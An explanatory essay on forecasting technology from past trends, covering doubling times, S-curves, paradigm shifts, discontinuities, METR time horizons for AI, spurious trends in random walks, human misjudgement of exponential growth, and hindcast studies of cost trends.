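# Forecasting technology from past trends, and the difficulty of predicting paradigm shifts

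## What does it mean to forecast a technology from its past?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine, material or technique will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the modern discipline arguably began in 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces. Since then, some forecasters have relied on expert judgement, while others have built models, written scenarios or extended a technology's past record into the future.

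Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which Dosi and Nelson (2009) give as two to three years in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*. The National Research Council holds that extrapolation can work well, but that the forecaster has to consider the forces that shaped the trend, because a large change in those forces can make the old data a poor guide. This is hard to do, because a chart of past performance does not show what drove it.

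### An invented series

Suppose engineers measure the performance of a new device every two years for a decade. The table gives their readings and the height of each reading on two charts, both 100 mm tall. One chart has an ordinary axis from 0 to 320. The other has a log scale from 10 to 320, on which equal distances represent equal multiples.

| Year | Performance | Height on the ordinary axis (mm) | Height on the log axis (mm) |
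|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 19 |
| 4 | 42 | 13 | 41 |
| 6 | 78 | 24 | 59 |
| 8 | 165 | 52 | 81 |
| 10 | 320 | 100 | 100 |

On the ordinary axis, the device seems to improve little for years and then rapidly, with half of the total rise in the last two years. On the log axis, the same data climb roughly 20 mm at every step and lie close to a straight line. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods.

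The natural summary of such a line is its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Over *t* years of growth from a starting value to a final one, it is

doubling time = *t* × ln 2 / ln(final value / starting value).

The doubling time here is 10 × 0.693 / 3.466, or 2.0 years. To extrapolate five years ahead, the forecaster doubles the last reading once for every doubling time in that period, which gives 320 × 2^(5/2), or about 1,810. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the forecast falls to 1,280. A forecaster who drew a straight line on the ordinary chart through the last two readings would get about 710. Forecasters therefore have to decide which pattern to treat as the trend before they can continue it.

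One way to check that decision is a hindcast, a test in which a method forecasts a past period using only the data available before it. A forecaster in year 6 would have seen growth from 10 to 78, computed a doubling time of 2.025 years, and predicted 307 for year 10. The actual value was 320, so the forecast was about 4% too low. The series is invented, however, and its growth was made regular for convenience.

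Forecasters can plot a technology's cost against cumulative production as well as against time. Dosi and Nelson describe a pattern in aircraft manufacturing that T. P. Wright published in 1936, in which unit cost *p* follows the power law *p* = α*X*^β, where *X* is cumulative production. If β is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by a fifth. When output grows exponentially, cost also falls exponentially with time, so the two kinds of trend become hard to tell apart.

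No physical quantity can double forever, and forecasters have long considered a second shape, the S-curve or sigmoid. It starts almost exponentially, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. It looks like a stretched letter S on an ordinary chart, and like a straight line that gradually bends to the horizontal on a log chart. The National Research Council describes two standard techniques, Gompertz and Fisher-Pry analysis, that fit such curves to a technology's history to estimate when a product is nearing maturity and likely to be replaced. If the invented device were on an S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000, its first decade would still look much as it does in the table.

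### Paradigms and trajectories

A curve of either shape describes how one number changed, but not what people did to change it. Their shared approach to a technical problem is usually called a paradigm, and it determines which solutions they try and how they measure progress.

The term "paradigm" comes from the study of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) used it for achievements that a whole research community recognises and that for a time supply it with model problems and solutions, such as Ptolemy's computation of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Kuhn called work under a paradigm normal science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares it to solving a crossword, because the solver expects an answer to exist and already knows what kind of method will find it. As solutions accumulate, scientists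 mostly ignore or explain away the results that do not fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. If enough troublesome anomalies build up, the community loses confidence in the paradigm and may abandon it for a rival. Kuhn considered such a scientific revolution different in kind from normal science, not just faster progress, because the community revises what it believed and may even lose explanations it used to have.

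Kuhn admitted in his preface that he had said almost nothing about technological advance. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) proposed that technologies have paradigms that do for engineers roughly what Kuhn's do for scientists. Dosi and Nelson later gave a fuller account, in which a technological paradigm includes a view of what users need, scientific and practical knowledge, favoured ways of attacking problems, and criteria for comparing products. It often includes a standard design as well, but pharmaceutical firms, for example, share search methods without producing similar molecules.

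Engineers who share all this tend to push in the same direction for a long time, and the path they trace is called a technological trajectory. In civil aircraft, for example, power, take-off weight, cruising speed and range improved together along lines that are straight on log scales. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) argues that because the paradigm constrains the rate and direction of change, this regularity should survive changes in market conditions such as relative prices, and any disruption to it should coincide with a radical change in the underlying knowledge. If this is right, forecasters have a reason to extrapolate a trend as long as the underlying knowledge doesn't change radically.

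Dosi and Nelson call any advance along an existing trajectory "normal" technical progress, however big or fast it is, and reserve "radical innovation" for advances that come with a new paradigm. Their example of radical innovation is the move from thermionic valves (the glass vacuum tubes of early electronics) to solid-state components such as transistors. Engineers working on valves worried about heat loss, the quality of the vacuum, size and reliability. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation became far more important. A forecaster in the valve era might have extrapolated heat loss correctly and still missed the growing importance of miniaturisation.

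Dosi and Nelson think that a trajectory within a paradigm gives practitioners a powerful picture of where their technology is heading, but not unbiased estimates of the time and cost of getting there or of the probability of success.

### Shifts, breaks and jumps

A paradigm shift is the replacement of one paradigm by another, rather than improvement within one. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of a trend, up or down, whatever its cause. A discontinuity is a sudden jump above a trend, measured by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. People often use "paradigm shift" for any surprising change in a trend, but it is better to keep the three terms separate.

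This measure of jumps comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studied historical technologies to see what they might suggest about abrupt progress in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a "moderate" discontinuity as at least 10 years of progress arriving at once, and a "large" one as at least 100. The same jump counts as a larger discontinuity on a slower trend. A tenfold jump amounts to less than seven years of progress on a trend that doubles every two years, but to more than 330 years on one that doubles every century.

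The invented device can show how the three differ. Its unbroken trend doubles every two years, giving 320 in year 10, 640 in year 12, 1,280 in year 14 and 2,560 in year 16.

| What happens just after year 10 | Year 12 | Year 14 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm shift only: a new kind of device takes over and keeps the old pace | 640 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Trend break only: research budgets shrink and the doubling time becomes four years | 453 | 640 | 905 |
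| Discontinuity only: one huge version of the old design brings ten years of progress at once, then the old pace resumes | 20,480 | 40,960 | 81,920 |

In the first row the change of method leaves no trace in the numbers at all.

Real cases are less clean, but they also show that discontinuities and new methods don't always occur together. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* lists jumps in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. The first telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it did use a new method, electricity instead of ships. A second cable in 1866 produced another jump, of 1,335 years, using the same method. For particle accelerators, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in any of the three performance measures it examined.

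Dosi expected the phenomena to go together, since he associated discontinuous change with the arrival of new paradigms. He may often be right, but that is a claim about history and should not be part of the definitions. Whether a trend appears to break also depends on what is charted. Field (1994) observes in the abstract of *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* that technology's fairly stable contribution to growth across the whole economy hides paths in single sectors that are often highly discontinuous. An economist using national statistics and a historian of signalling could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a trend broke in the same decades, and both could be right.

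### The argument about AI

People now apply this reasoning most eagerly to artificial intelligence, particularly to learning-based methods, in which a system acquires its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of rules written by people. In a chess program built on hand-written rules, for example, programmers decide how many points a bishop is worth and which positions deserve a bonus. A learning-based program starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, plays many games, and changes the numbers after each result to make winning moves more likely. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, also start with adjustable parameters, but they are trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers have found scaling laws for these models, which are measured regularities that link a model's prediction error to the computing power, data and parameters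 used to train it.

Prediction error says little to an outsider about what a system can do, and several groups have looked for a more telling quantity to plot. The most prominent is the time horizon of METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how the measurement works. METR has 228 tasks, broadly from software engineering. It timed human professionals on them, typically with about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of the successful ones; for 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's value. AI systems then attempt the same tasks repeatedly and without help. Their success rate falls as the human time rises, so METR fits a curve to the results and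 reads off the human time at which it crosses 50%. In METR's original method the curve for each system is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

For GPT-4, Nguyen and Fithian give a horizon of 4 minutes. The method ignores how long the machine takes, so this does not mean that GPT-4 worked for four minutes. The horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks and the curve, not a direct measurement. But the fitting does not use the systems' release dates, so if the horizons of successive systems form a straight line on a log scale, the fitting procedure did not produce that line.

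With a quantity to plot, the argument is short:

1. Learning-based AI has improved steadily.
2. Steady trends in technology tend to continue.
3. So AI progress will continue at this rate by these methods.

"Steadily" here means at a constant rate of growth, not by constant amounts. Because the second premise includes the word "tend", the conclusion can be no more than probable. How probable it is depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports ten large and clear discontinuities across 37 trends, but the group had gone looking for abrupt progress, so its collection would be a poor reference class for estimating how often jumps occur in technology at large.

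The conclusion can turn out false because the rate of improvement falls, which makes the forecast too high, or because it rises, which makes the forecast too low. If the invented device's doubling time dropped from two years to one, its performance five years later would be 10,240 rather than the 1,810 forecast, more than five times as high.

A change of method makes a forecast fail in a different way, because the technology may keep improving at the predicted rate but no longer by the predicted methods. Whether a change counts as a new paradigm depends on how broadly one defines the term. Dosi and Nelson use it fairly narrowly, for technologies on the scale of the internal combustion engine or the semiconductor, and they note that other scholars apply it to whole constellations of technologies such as electricity. "Learning-based methods" is a broad category, so a new way of training neural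 networks could be a paradigm shift to engineers who have to relearn their trade, but a step along the same trajectory to someone who only distinguishes learned behaviour from hand-coded behaviour.

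## Why are past trend lines persuasive?

The argument about AI progress assumes that steady trends in technology tend to continue. Many people believe this as soon as they see a straight line on a chart, before anyone has counted how often such trends continue. They have some good reasons, but a line can also look convincing when it is weak evidence about the future.

### What a trend line has in its favour

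A forecaster can extend a past trend without identifying its many causes. The performance of a computer chip depends on materials, machinery, design software, the number of engineers and what customers will pay. A forecaster who predicted each of these separately could get any of them wrong, and would then have to guess how they interact. The past growth rate already reflects their combined effect, including the usual delays and failed projects.

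A trend can also continue because engineers have more ways to sustain it than sceptics consider. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that pessimists often conclude that progress will stop because one step on one route to a goal looks too hard. Suppose a machine needs five working components, and any one design for a component has a 70% chance of working. With one design for each, the chance that all five components work is 0.7⁵, or 17%. With three independent designs for each, the chance that a given component has at least one working design is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance that the whole machine works rises to 87%. In practice, alternatives are rarely independent, because one physical limit or a shortage of money can rule out all of them. The essay accepts that a law of physics, or a bottleneck with no way round it, can justify pessimism.

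Trend forecasts are also easy to check. They give a number for a date, so anyone can compare them with the outcome or test the method on older data. Nobody can do either with a prediction that "a breakthrough will transform the field".

Forecasters have no data on an unknown successor technology. In the valve era, for example, they had years of data on valves and none on transistors, so it was sensible to start from the valve trend. But a lack of data about successors doesn't make one unlikely, so it is a poor reason to be confident that the trend will continue.

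A correct trend can still lead to a wrong conclusion. *Generalizing from One Trend*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968, based on population growth, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The population did keep growing, by more than he had thought would bring disaster. But he had neglected the growth in food production, which left the average person with more calories than before.

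### Good fits to random series

A straight line can fit a series well even when the series has no underlying trend. The standard example is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous value plus a random shock. Later shocks cancel earlier ones only by chance, so the series can wander a long way up or down.

The digits of π, which have no known pattern, give an example that anyone can repeat. Start at 0, then go up 1 for every odd digit and down 1 for every even digit, beginning with 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The ordinary least-squares line through the first 20 values is

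value = 0.67 + 0.355 × step.

Its R² is 0.85, which means that the line accounts for 85% of the series' variation around its average. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit, and 0 would mean that the line fits no better than a flat line at the average.

| Step | Actual value | Line fitted to steps 1–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 25 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 4 | 11.3 |
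| 35 | 3 | 13.1 |
| 40 | 4 | 14.9 |

At step 20, a forecaster would have had a trend line with a good fit and a plausible growth rate. By step 40, that line reaches almost 15, but the series is at 4. A new line fitted to all 40 values has an R² of 0.001.

The first 20 digits happen to produce a walk that looks more like a trend than most do. *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1984) found that regressing a trendless random walk on time typically gives an R² of around 0.44. This figure doesn't depend on the length of the series, because a long random walk seen from a distance looks like a short one seen close up. Collecting more readings therefore doesn't make the false trend go away.

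The residuals, the gaps between the series and the fitted line, showed only about 14% as much variation as the original series. This is compatible with an R² of 0.44 because R² compares the residuals with the series' spread around its own average, while the 14% compares them with the larger spread that the shocks produce around the starting point. A forecaster who judges a forecast's uncertainty by the size of the residuals will be far too confident.

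Conventional statistical tests don't solve the problem. Nelson and Kang found them strongly biased towards detecting a trend where none exists. The tests assume that readings are largely independent, but each value in a random walk is the previous value plus a random change. A common adjustment, the Cochrane-Orcutt correction, only partly helped.

The forecaster may then find false patterns in what remains after subtracting the trend line. In *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981), Nelson and Kang showed that a random walk minus its fitted line appears to move in cycles, with a typical period of 0.83 times the length of the record. Someone could therefore see a 33-year wave of fast and slow progress in 40 years of random-walk data. In a later paper, they add that pairs of random walks can look correlated after detrending, so comparing one detrended chart with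 another may only increase the false confidence.

Technology tends to improve because engineers seldom forget how to make the better version of a device. A chart of the best performance so far can never fall, but the size of each improvement may still be largely random. On a log scale, a series of random percentage gains is a random walk with an upward drift, and a straight line will usually fit it closely. The growth is real in that case, but nothing pulls the series back to the line after a few bad years.

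### Log scales and famous trends

A log scale makes compounding visible, but it also makes large errors look small. On a chart 100 mm tall that runs from 1 to 1,000,000, a reading at half the predicted value lies only 5 mm below the line. Suppose the invented device from the previous section is at 320 and improves for another 20 years. It reaches 327,680 if its doubling time is 2 years and 81,920 if its doubling time is 2.5 years. The first forecast is four times the second, but they end only 10 mm apart on this chart.

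Readers also misjudge amounts on log charts. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed students in Vilnius invented Covid-19 case counts for three countries, on either a linear or a log scale, and analysed 95 sets of answers. One question concerned a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on the log axis. The right answer was 300, which 86% of the students with the linear chart chose. Only 42% of those with the log chart did, and many others in that group chose 500. When asked in which of two periods cases had risen more, 95% of the linear group and 42% of the log group answered correctly. Computer science students did not do significantly better than language students.

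A log chart can also affect how serious the numbers feel. A study quoted in Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) found that people who saw Covid-19 deaths on a log scale predicted more deaths than people who saw a linear scale, but said they were less worried. They were still more willing to keep non-essential businesses closed.

People tend to discuss trends that have lasted long enough to be noticed, and few chart one that stopped after three years. Even an accurate chart therefore usually shows a trend that was selected for lasting. Moore's law, which chip makers came to use as a target as well as a forecast, is famous partly because it continued for decades.

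Suppose 1,000 steady trends begin in the same year, and each has a 10% chance of ending in any given year. About 122 will still be running after 20 years. Each survivor has an unbroken 20-year record, but its chance of ending is the same as it was at the start, 10% in the next year and 41% within five years. A forecaster who looked only at the survivors' records would conclude that steady trends almost never end.

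A long record does give information about a trend's future if some trends are sturdier than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 trends have a 2% yearly chance of ending and the other half have an 18% chance. After 20 years, about 334 of the sturdy trends and only 9 of the fragile ones remain, so the survivors' average chance of ending in the next year is 2.4%. To know whether trends differ in this way, forecasters need to know how many ended early, but records of those trends are the hardest to find.

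Critics of extrapolation also choose their examples from a biased collection. *Generalizing from One Trend* cites *Dow 36,000*, a book whose authors predicted in 1999, shortly before the dot-com bubble burst, that US share prices would soar. People remember that forecast because it failed so badly. A list of such failures is no better a reference class than a list of famous successes.

### How people continue a series by eye

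If people simply trusted trends too much, experiments should show them extending every trend too far. Investors often do something similar. In *Betting on trends*, De Bondt (1993) used nearly 38,000 forecasts of share prices and exchange rates and found that non-experts expected apparent trends to continue. They were optimistic after markets rose and pessimistic after they fell. But the range of outcomes they considered possible was skewed in the opposite direction, so someone who forecast a rise left more room for a result below the forecast than above it.

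In surveys analyzed by Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), investors also tended to expect higher returns after the market had done well.

Not everyone expects past trends to continue, and people can revise that expectation. *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found that customers of an online bank disagreed widely about whether good returns tend to follow good returns. The researchers told half of them that the historical correlation between successive market returns was close to zero. These customers revised their expectations, and the information still affected their share purchases months later, during the Covid-19 crash.

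People who see a plain series with a clear slope tend to make the opposite mistake, known as trend damping. They forecast values below upward trend lines and above downward ones. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, found this pattern when they gave 350 MBA students 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and presentation. The students responded to the trend differently from a simple regression, and their confidence intervals took too little account of randomness.

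One explanation is that people start from the last value and don't adjust far enough. Another is that they drift towards the average of the trends they have seen during the experiment. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) proposed a third explanation, that people have learned from experience that growth usually slows. They ran three experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

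In their first experiment, people saw sales figures for 50 periods and clicked on a graph to forecast the next eight. Harvey and Reimers generated the figures from

*y* = 50 + 300(*x*/50)^*k*

and added random noise. The curve flattens if *k* is below 1, is straight if *k* is 1, and accelerates if *k* is above 1. Across 662 participants, forecasts were mostly too low for the steeper curves. For the curves that were flattening fastest, however, they were too high, which people would not produce if they merely failed to adjust far enough from the last value. More noise made both errors larger. The same curve also received higher forecasts from people whose other curves were steeper.

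The second experiment used straight lines and paid people for accuracy, and the results were similar. People overestimated the gentlest slopes and underestimated the steepest.

In the third experiment, each person saw just one series, so they had no other trends to average. In the 965 sets of forecasts that Harvey and Reimers analysed, people still flattened straight and accelerating series and overshot the one that was levelling off, though by less. This supports the idea that they brought expectations from outside the laboratory. Forecasts were also higher when the graph was labelled "profit" than when it was labelled "losses".

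Harvey and Reimers consider damping generally sensible, and note that statisticians improved longer-range forecasts of 1,001 real series by damping the trends. They also cite a 1983 study by Keren, in which people in Canada and Israel forecast food prices from tables of exponentially rising figures. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, flattened the growth much less than the Canadians did.

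### Exponential growth

The largest underestimates come from exponential series. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, where each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the result with a simple model. If the true growth factor per step is e^*b*, people continue the series as if it were

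α e^(β*b*),

where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. In the series above, *b* is 1. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by only 1.22 at each step, and five steps later would predict 403. The correct answer is about 22,000.

More data made forecasts worse in an experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers. They described the same growth to 128 psychology students with three, five or seven numbers and gave them 20 seconds per problem. When the numbers covered the same five years, forecasts from three numbers were about three times as high as forecasts from seven. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people look at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more numbers cover the same period. However, the students who saw fewer numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate, just more willing to give a large answer.

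People underestimate exponential growth even when it has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth over those days by 45.7%.

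Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential ones. This is hard to reconcile with the damping of straight lines that Harvey and Reimers observed. One possible reason for the difference is that Harvey and Reimers presented their lines as sales or profits, which may have prompted people to think about what usually happens to a growing business.

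### When people extrapolate too much and too little

Investors extrapolate too much and experimental subjects too little, largely because they are forecasting different kinds of series. If successive stock returns are almost unrelated, any extrapolation of a recent rise is excessive. An exponential series in the laboratory keeps growing at the same rate, so any forecast that growth will slow is wrong. A person who expected recent growth to persist moderately in every series would therefore make both errors.

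Harvey and Reimers, whose results fit this account, add that people forecasting a series of independent values with no trend stay too close to the last value, as if recent ups and downs would persist. People thus tend to extrapolate recent movements too far when these are mostly noise or growth is already levelling off, and not far enough when growth is steep or accelerating and its causes remain in place. Forecasting real technologies is harder because forecasters don't know which of these situations they are in.

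The same person can guess too low or too high depending on how the data is presented. In Ciccione and colleagues' experiment, people underestimated exponential growth less when the data was plotted on a log scale, and also when the noise was removed. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked their students which of two countries a third would come to resemble, and 96% answered correctly from the log chart, compared with 60% from the linear one. But when the students had to give a number for a future day, they guessed too low from the linear chart and too high from the log chart.

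Other changes of format also help. Wagenaar and Timmers report that people do better with tables than with graphs, and better with falling series than with rising ones. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), about a quarter of the people who saw falling numbers extrapolated them correctly. A forecaster can often turn a rising series into a falling one, such as by plotting the cost of a calculation instead of the number of calculations a dollar buys. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite evidence that people underestimate growth less when they are given a doubling time instead of a growth rate.

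People's confidence also depends on how the question is asked. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* tested trading-room professionals from a large bank and students. They were underconfident when estimating the probability of a trend and overconfident when giving a range for future values.

A typical technology forecast has a log axis, a smooth fitted line and a stated doubling time. This format corrects people's common tendency to underestimate compound growth. But it also lets them forecast by extending a straight line, which they do readily, so they may be less likely to allow for a slowdown than if they saw a steep curve on an ordinary chart.

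## How often do technology trends hold, and how often do they break?

To measure how often trends continue, a forecaster has to apply one forecasting rule to many technologies and count the errors, rather than rely on famous trends and failures. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using hindcasts of the unit costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

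### A random walk with drift

Their model is the random walk with drift from the previous section, except that it drifts downwards because costs fall. If *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock. The volatility *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, so in an average year the cost of a transistor fell to e^−0.50, or 61%, of its previous level.

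A random walk does not tend to return to a fitted line, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that this method gave more accurate forecasts on average than an ordinary regression on time, especially over short periods.

The forecasting rule averages the last *m* yearly changes in cost and continues at that average rate from the latest cost. For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond set *m* to 5, so each forecast used just six years of data. They treated each possible year of each record as the present and forecast the cost in every later year of that record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they based their main results on the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead.

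Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, or because the forecaster has misjudged the drift and repeats the mistake every year. Farmer and Lafond derived the average squared error to expect τ years ahead, in units of the yearly variance *K*²:

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

Inside the second bracket, τ comes from the new shocks and τ²/*m* from the error in estimating the drift. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the volatility from the same few changes. It is close to 1 unless *m* is small.

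Suppose a forecaster has 20 yearly changes in transistor costs and looks ten years ahead. The formula gives 19/17 × (10 + 100/20), or 16.8. Its square root is 4.09, and multiplying by the volatility of 0.24 gives a typical error of 0.98 on the log scale, which is a factor of e^0.98, or 2.7. The forecast is a fall of e^5, or about 150-fold. A typical error in either direction would make the actual fall about 56-fold or about 400-fold, and even the smaller fall would make transistors dozens of times cheaper. With only five yearly changes, the typical error would grow to a factor of 6.4.

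The same rule is much less useful for primary aluminium, which has a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.08. Based on 20 yearly changes, the ten-year forecast is a fall of 18%, but the typical error is a factor of 1.4. Even if the model is exactly right, there is about a one in four chance that aluminium will cost more in ten years than it does now. Such a rise would not mean the trend had broken, because ordinary shocks can hide a slow trend for a decade.

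### How the forecasts did

The errors grew with the forecasting period much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. They allowed for it by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. With a θ of 0.63, the adjusted formula matched the errors well at nearly all periods up to 20 years.

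The table applies both versions to transistors, again with 20 yearly changes.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error without autocorrelation | Typical error with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 1.9 | factor of 2.3 |
| 10 | 150-fold | factor of 2.7 | factor of 3.7 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 5.0 | factor of 8.8 |

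Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the errors they had already measured. When they estimated θ from the individual records, the average was only about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. Trend breaks may explain part of the gap. After a lasting slowdown, costs exceed the forecast for several years in a row, and this model can only represent those years as a run of related shocks. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that several of their records contain clear breaks, which they did not model. The measured errors include the effects of these breaks, however, and they conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

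Their strongest evidence that the trends were stable is that forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16. The errors shrank roughly as they should if each technology has a fixed drift. If rates of progress changed often, forecasts based on only the last few years would have done better. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test longer windows.

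For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond also detected no tendency to predict too much or too little progress. Beyond that, costs fell somewhat less than forecast, though fewer records were long enough to test this.

A forecast of this kind includes a range of outcomes around the trend line. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond predicted that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year. They also estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

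### Which technologies entered the test

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. Those 13 include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil, petrol, maize and refined sugar. The exclusion made sense because they wanted to study technologies that improve. But they applied the test to each complete record, including years that a forecaster in the past couldn't have seen. If a technology improved for ten years and then became more expensive, it could fail the test, and its bad forecasts would be left out of the results. The hindcasts therefore measure how well extrapolation works for technologies that turned out to improve over their whole record. A forecaster who has seen only the years of improvement doesn't know whether a technology belongs to that group.

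Experts might not have predicted the excluded cases any better. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

The collection is also lopsided because the researchers took whatever data they could find. Nearly three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of raw materials for plastics. Forecasts made in 1970 for 1975 would have been a harder test.

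The 8,212 forecasts are far from independent, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their data. Technologies with long records also contribute far more forecasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 forecasts, a third of the total, while DNA sequencing accounts for 28. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting each technology equally made no qualitative difference, and that the errors grew in the same way when they removed a random half of the technologies. To judge statistical significance, they ran the same procedure on thousands of simulated collections. These checks address the overlap and the uneven weights, but not the technologies missing from the collection.

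Finally, the hindcasts cover only costs. Television sets got much better as their price fell, so the price record understates how fast they improved. Farmer and Lafond expect that better units of measurement would make the forecasts more accurate. They are less optimistic about applying the method to production volumes, which seem more likely to depart systematically from exponential growth.

### Does cumulative production forecast better than time?

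If engineers learn mainly by making things, Wright's power law, which links cost to cumulative production, should forecast costs better than a trend based on time alone. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested this in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using hindcasts for 51 products and technologies. In their version of the law, also called an experience curve, each year's change in log cost equals β times the change in log cumulative production, plus a random shock.

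Among the products studied, forecasting cost from cumulative production tends to work about as well as forecasting it from time. For most of them, cumulative production grew exponentially and fairly smoothly, which makes the two kinds of trend hard to tell apart. For example, if β, the exponent relating cost to cumulative production, is −0.32 and cumulative production grows by about 10% a year, both methods forecast that cost will fall by about 3% a year.

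This near-tie is less favourable to the experience curve than it sounds, because Lafond and colleagues gave their forecasts the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. They also cite research on technologies that improved considerably with almost no commercial production. But an earlier test by Alberth (2008) found experience curves far superior to time trends, so the question isn't entirely settled.

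Time trends and experience curves give different forecasts if production suddenly speeds up. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels can use an experience curve, but not a time trend, to estimate how extra production would affect their price, provided that production really causes costs to fall. But the experience curve's errors also grow when production speeds up. Suppose production grew steadily for the past 20 years and will grow twice as fast for the next ten. In the formula that Lafond and colleagues derive, the part of the squared error that comes from misjudging the slope quadruples, which doubles the total from 15 to 30 times the yearly variance.

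### Damped trends

Forecasters can also assume that a trend will continue but gradually weaken. The standard method multiplies the trend by a damping factor φ between 0 and 1 for each further year, so that the forecast *h* years ahead is

last value + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × yearly trend.

With a φ of 0.9, the forecaster expects 90% of the current trend next year, 81% the year after, and 35% in the tenth year.

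Harvey and Reimers defend damping by citing its success with 1,001 series, a result from Gardner and McKenzie (1985). Gardner and McKenzie used data from the first M-competition, in which the statistician Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues compared forecasting methods on data not used to fit them. Later M-competitions, with thousands more series, mostly also supported damping.

But the M-competition series came largely from firms, industries and national economies, where growth in sales or output often fades. Strong damping would have greatly underestimated progress in transistors. With a φ of 0.9, the forecast fall over ten years is 19-fold instead of 150-fold, and it never exceeds 90-fold at any horizon. Even a φ of 0.98 cuts the ten-year forecast to 88-fold. Farmer and Lafond's results support little or no damping of technology cost trends for the first decade, and perhaps slight damping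 after that, when progress started to fall short of their forecasts.

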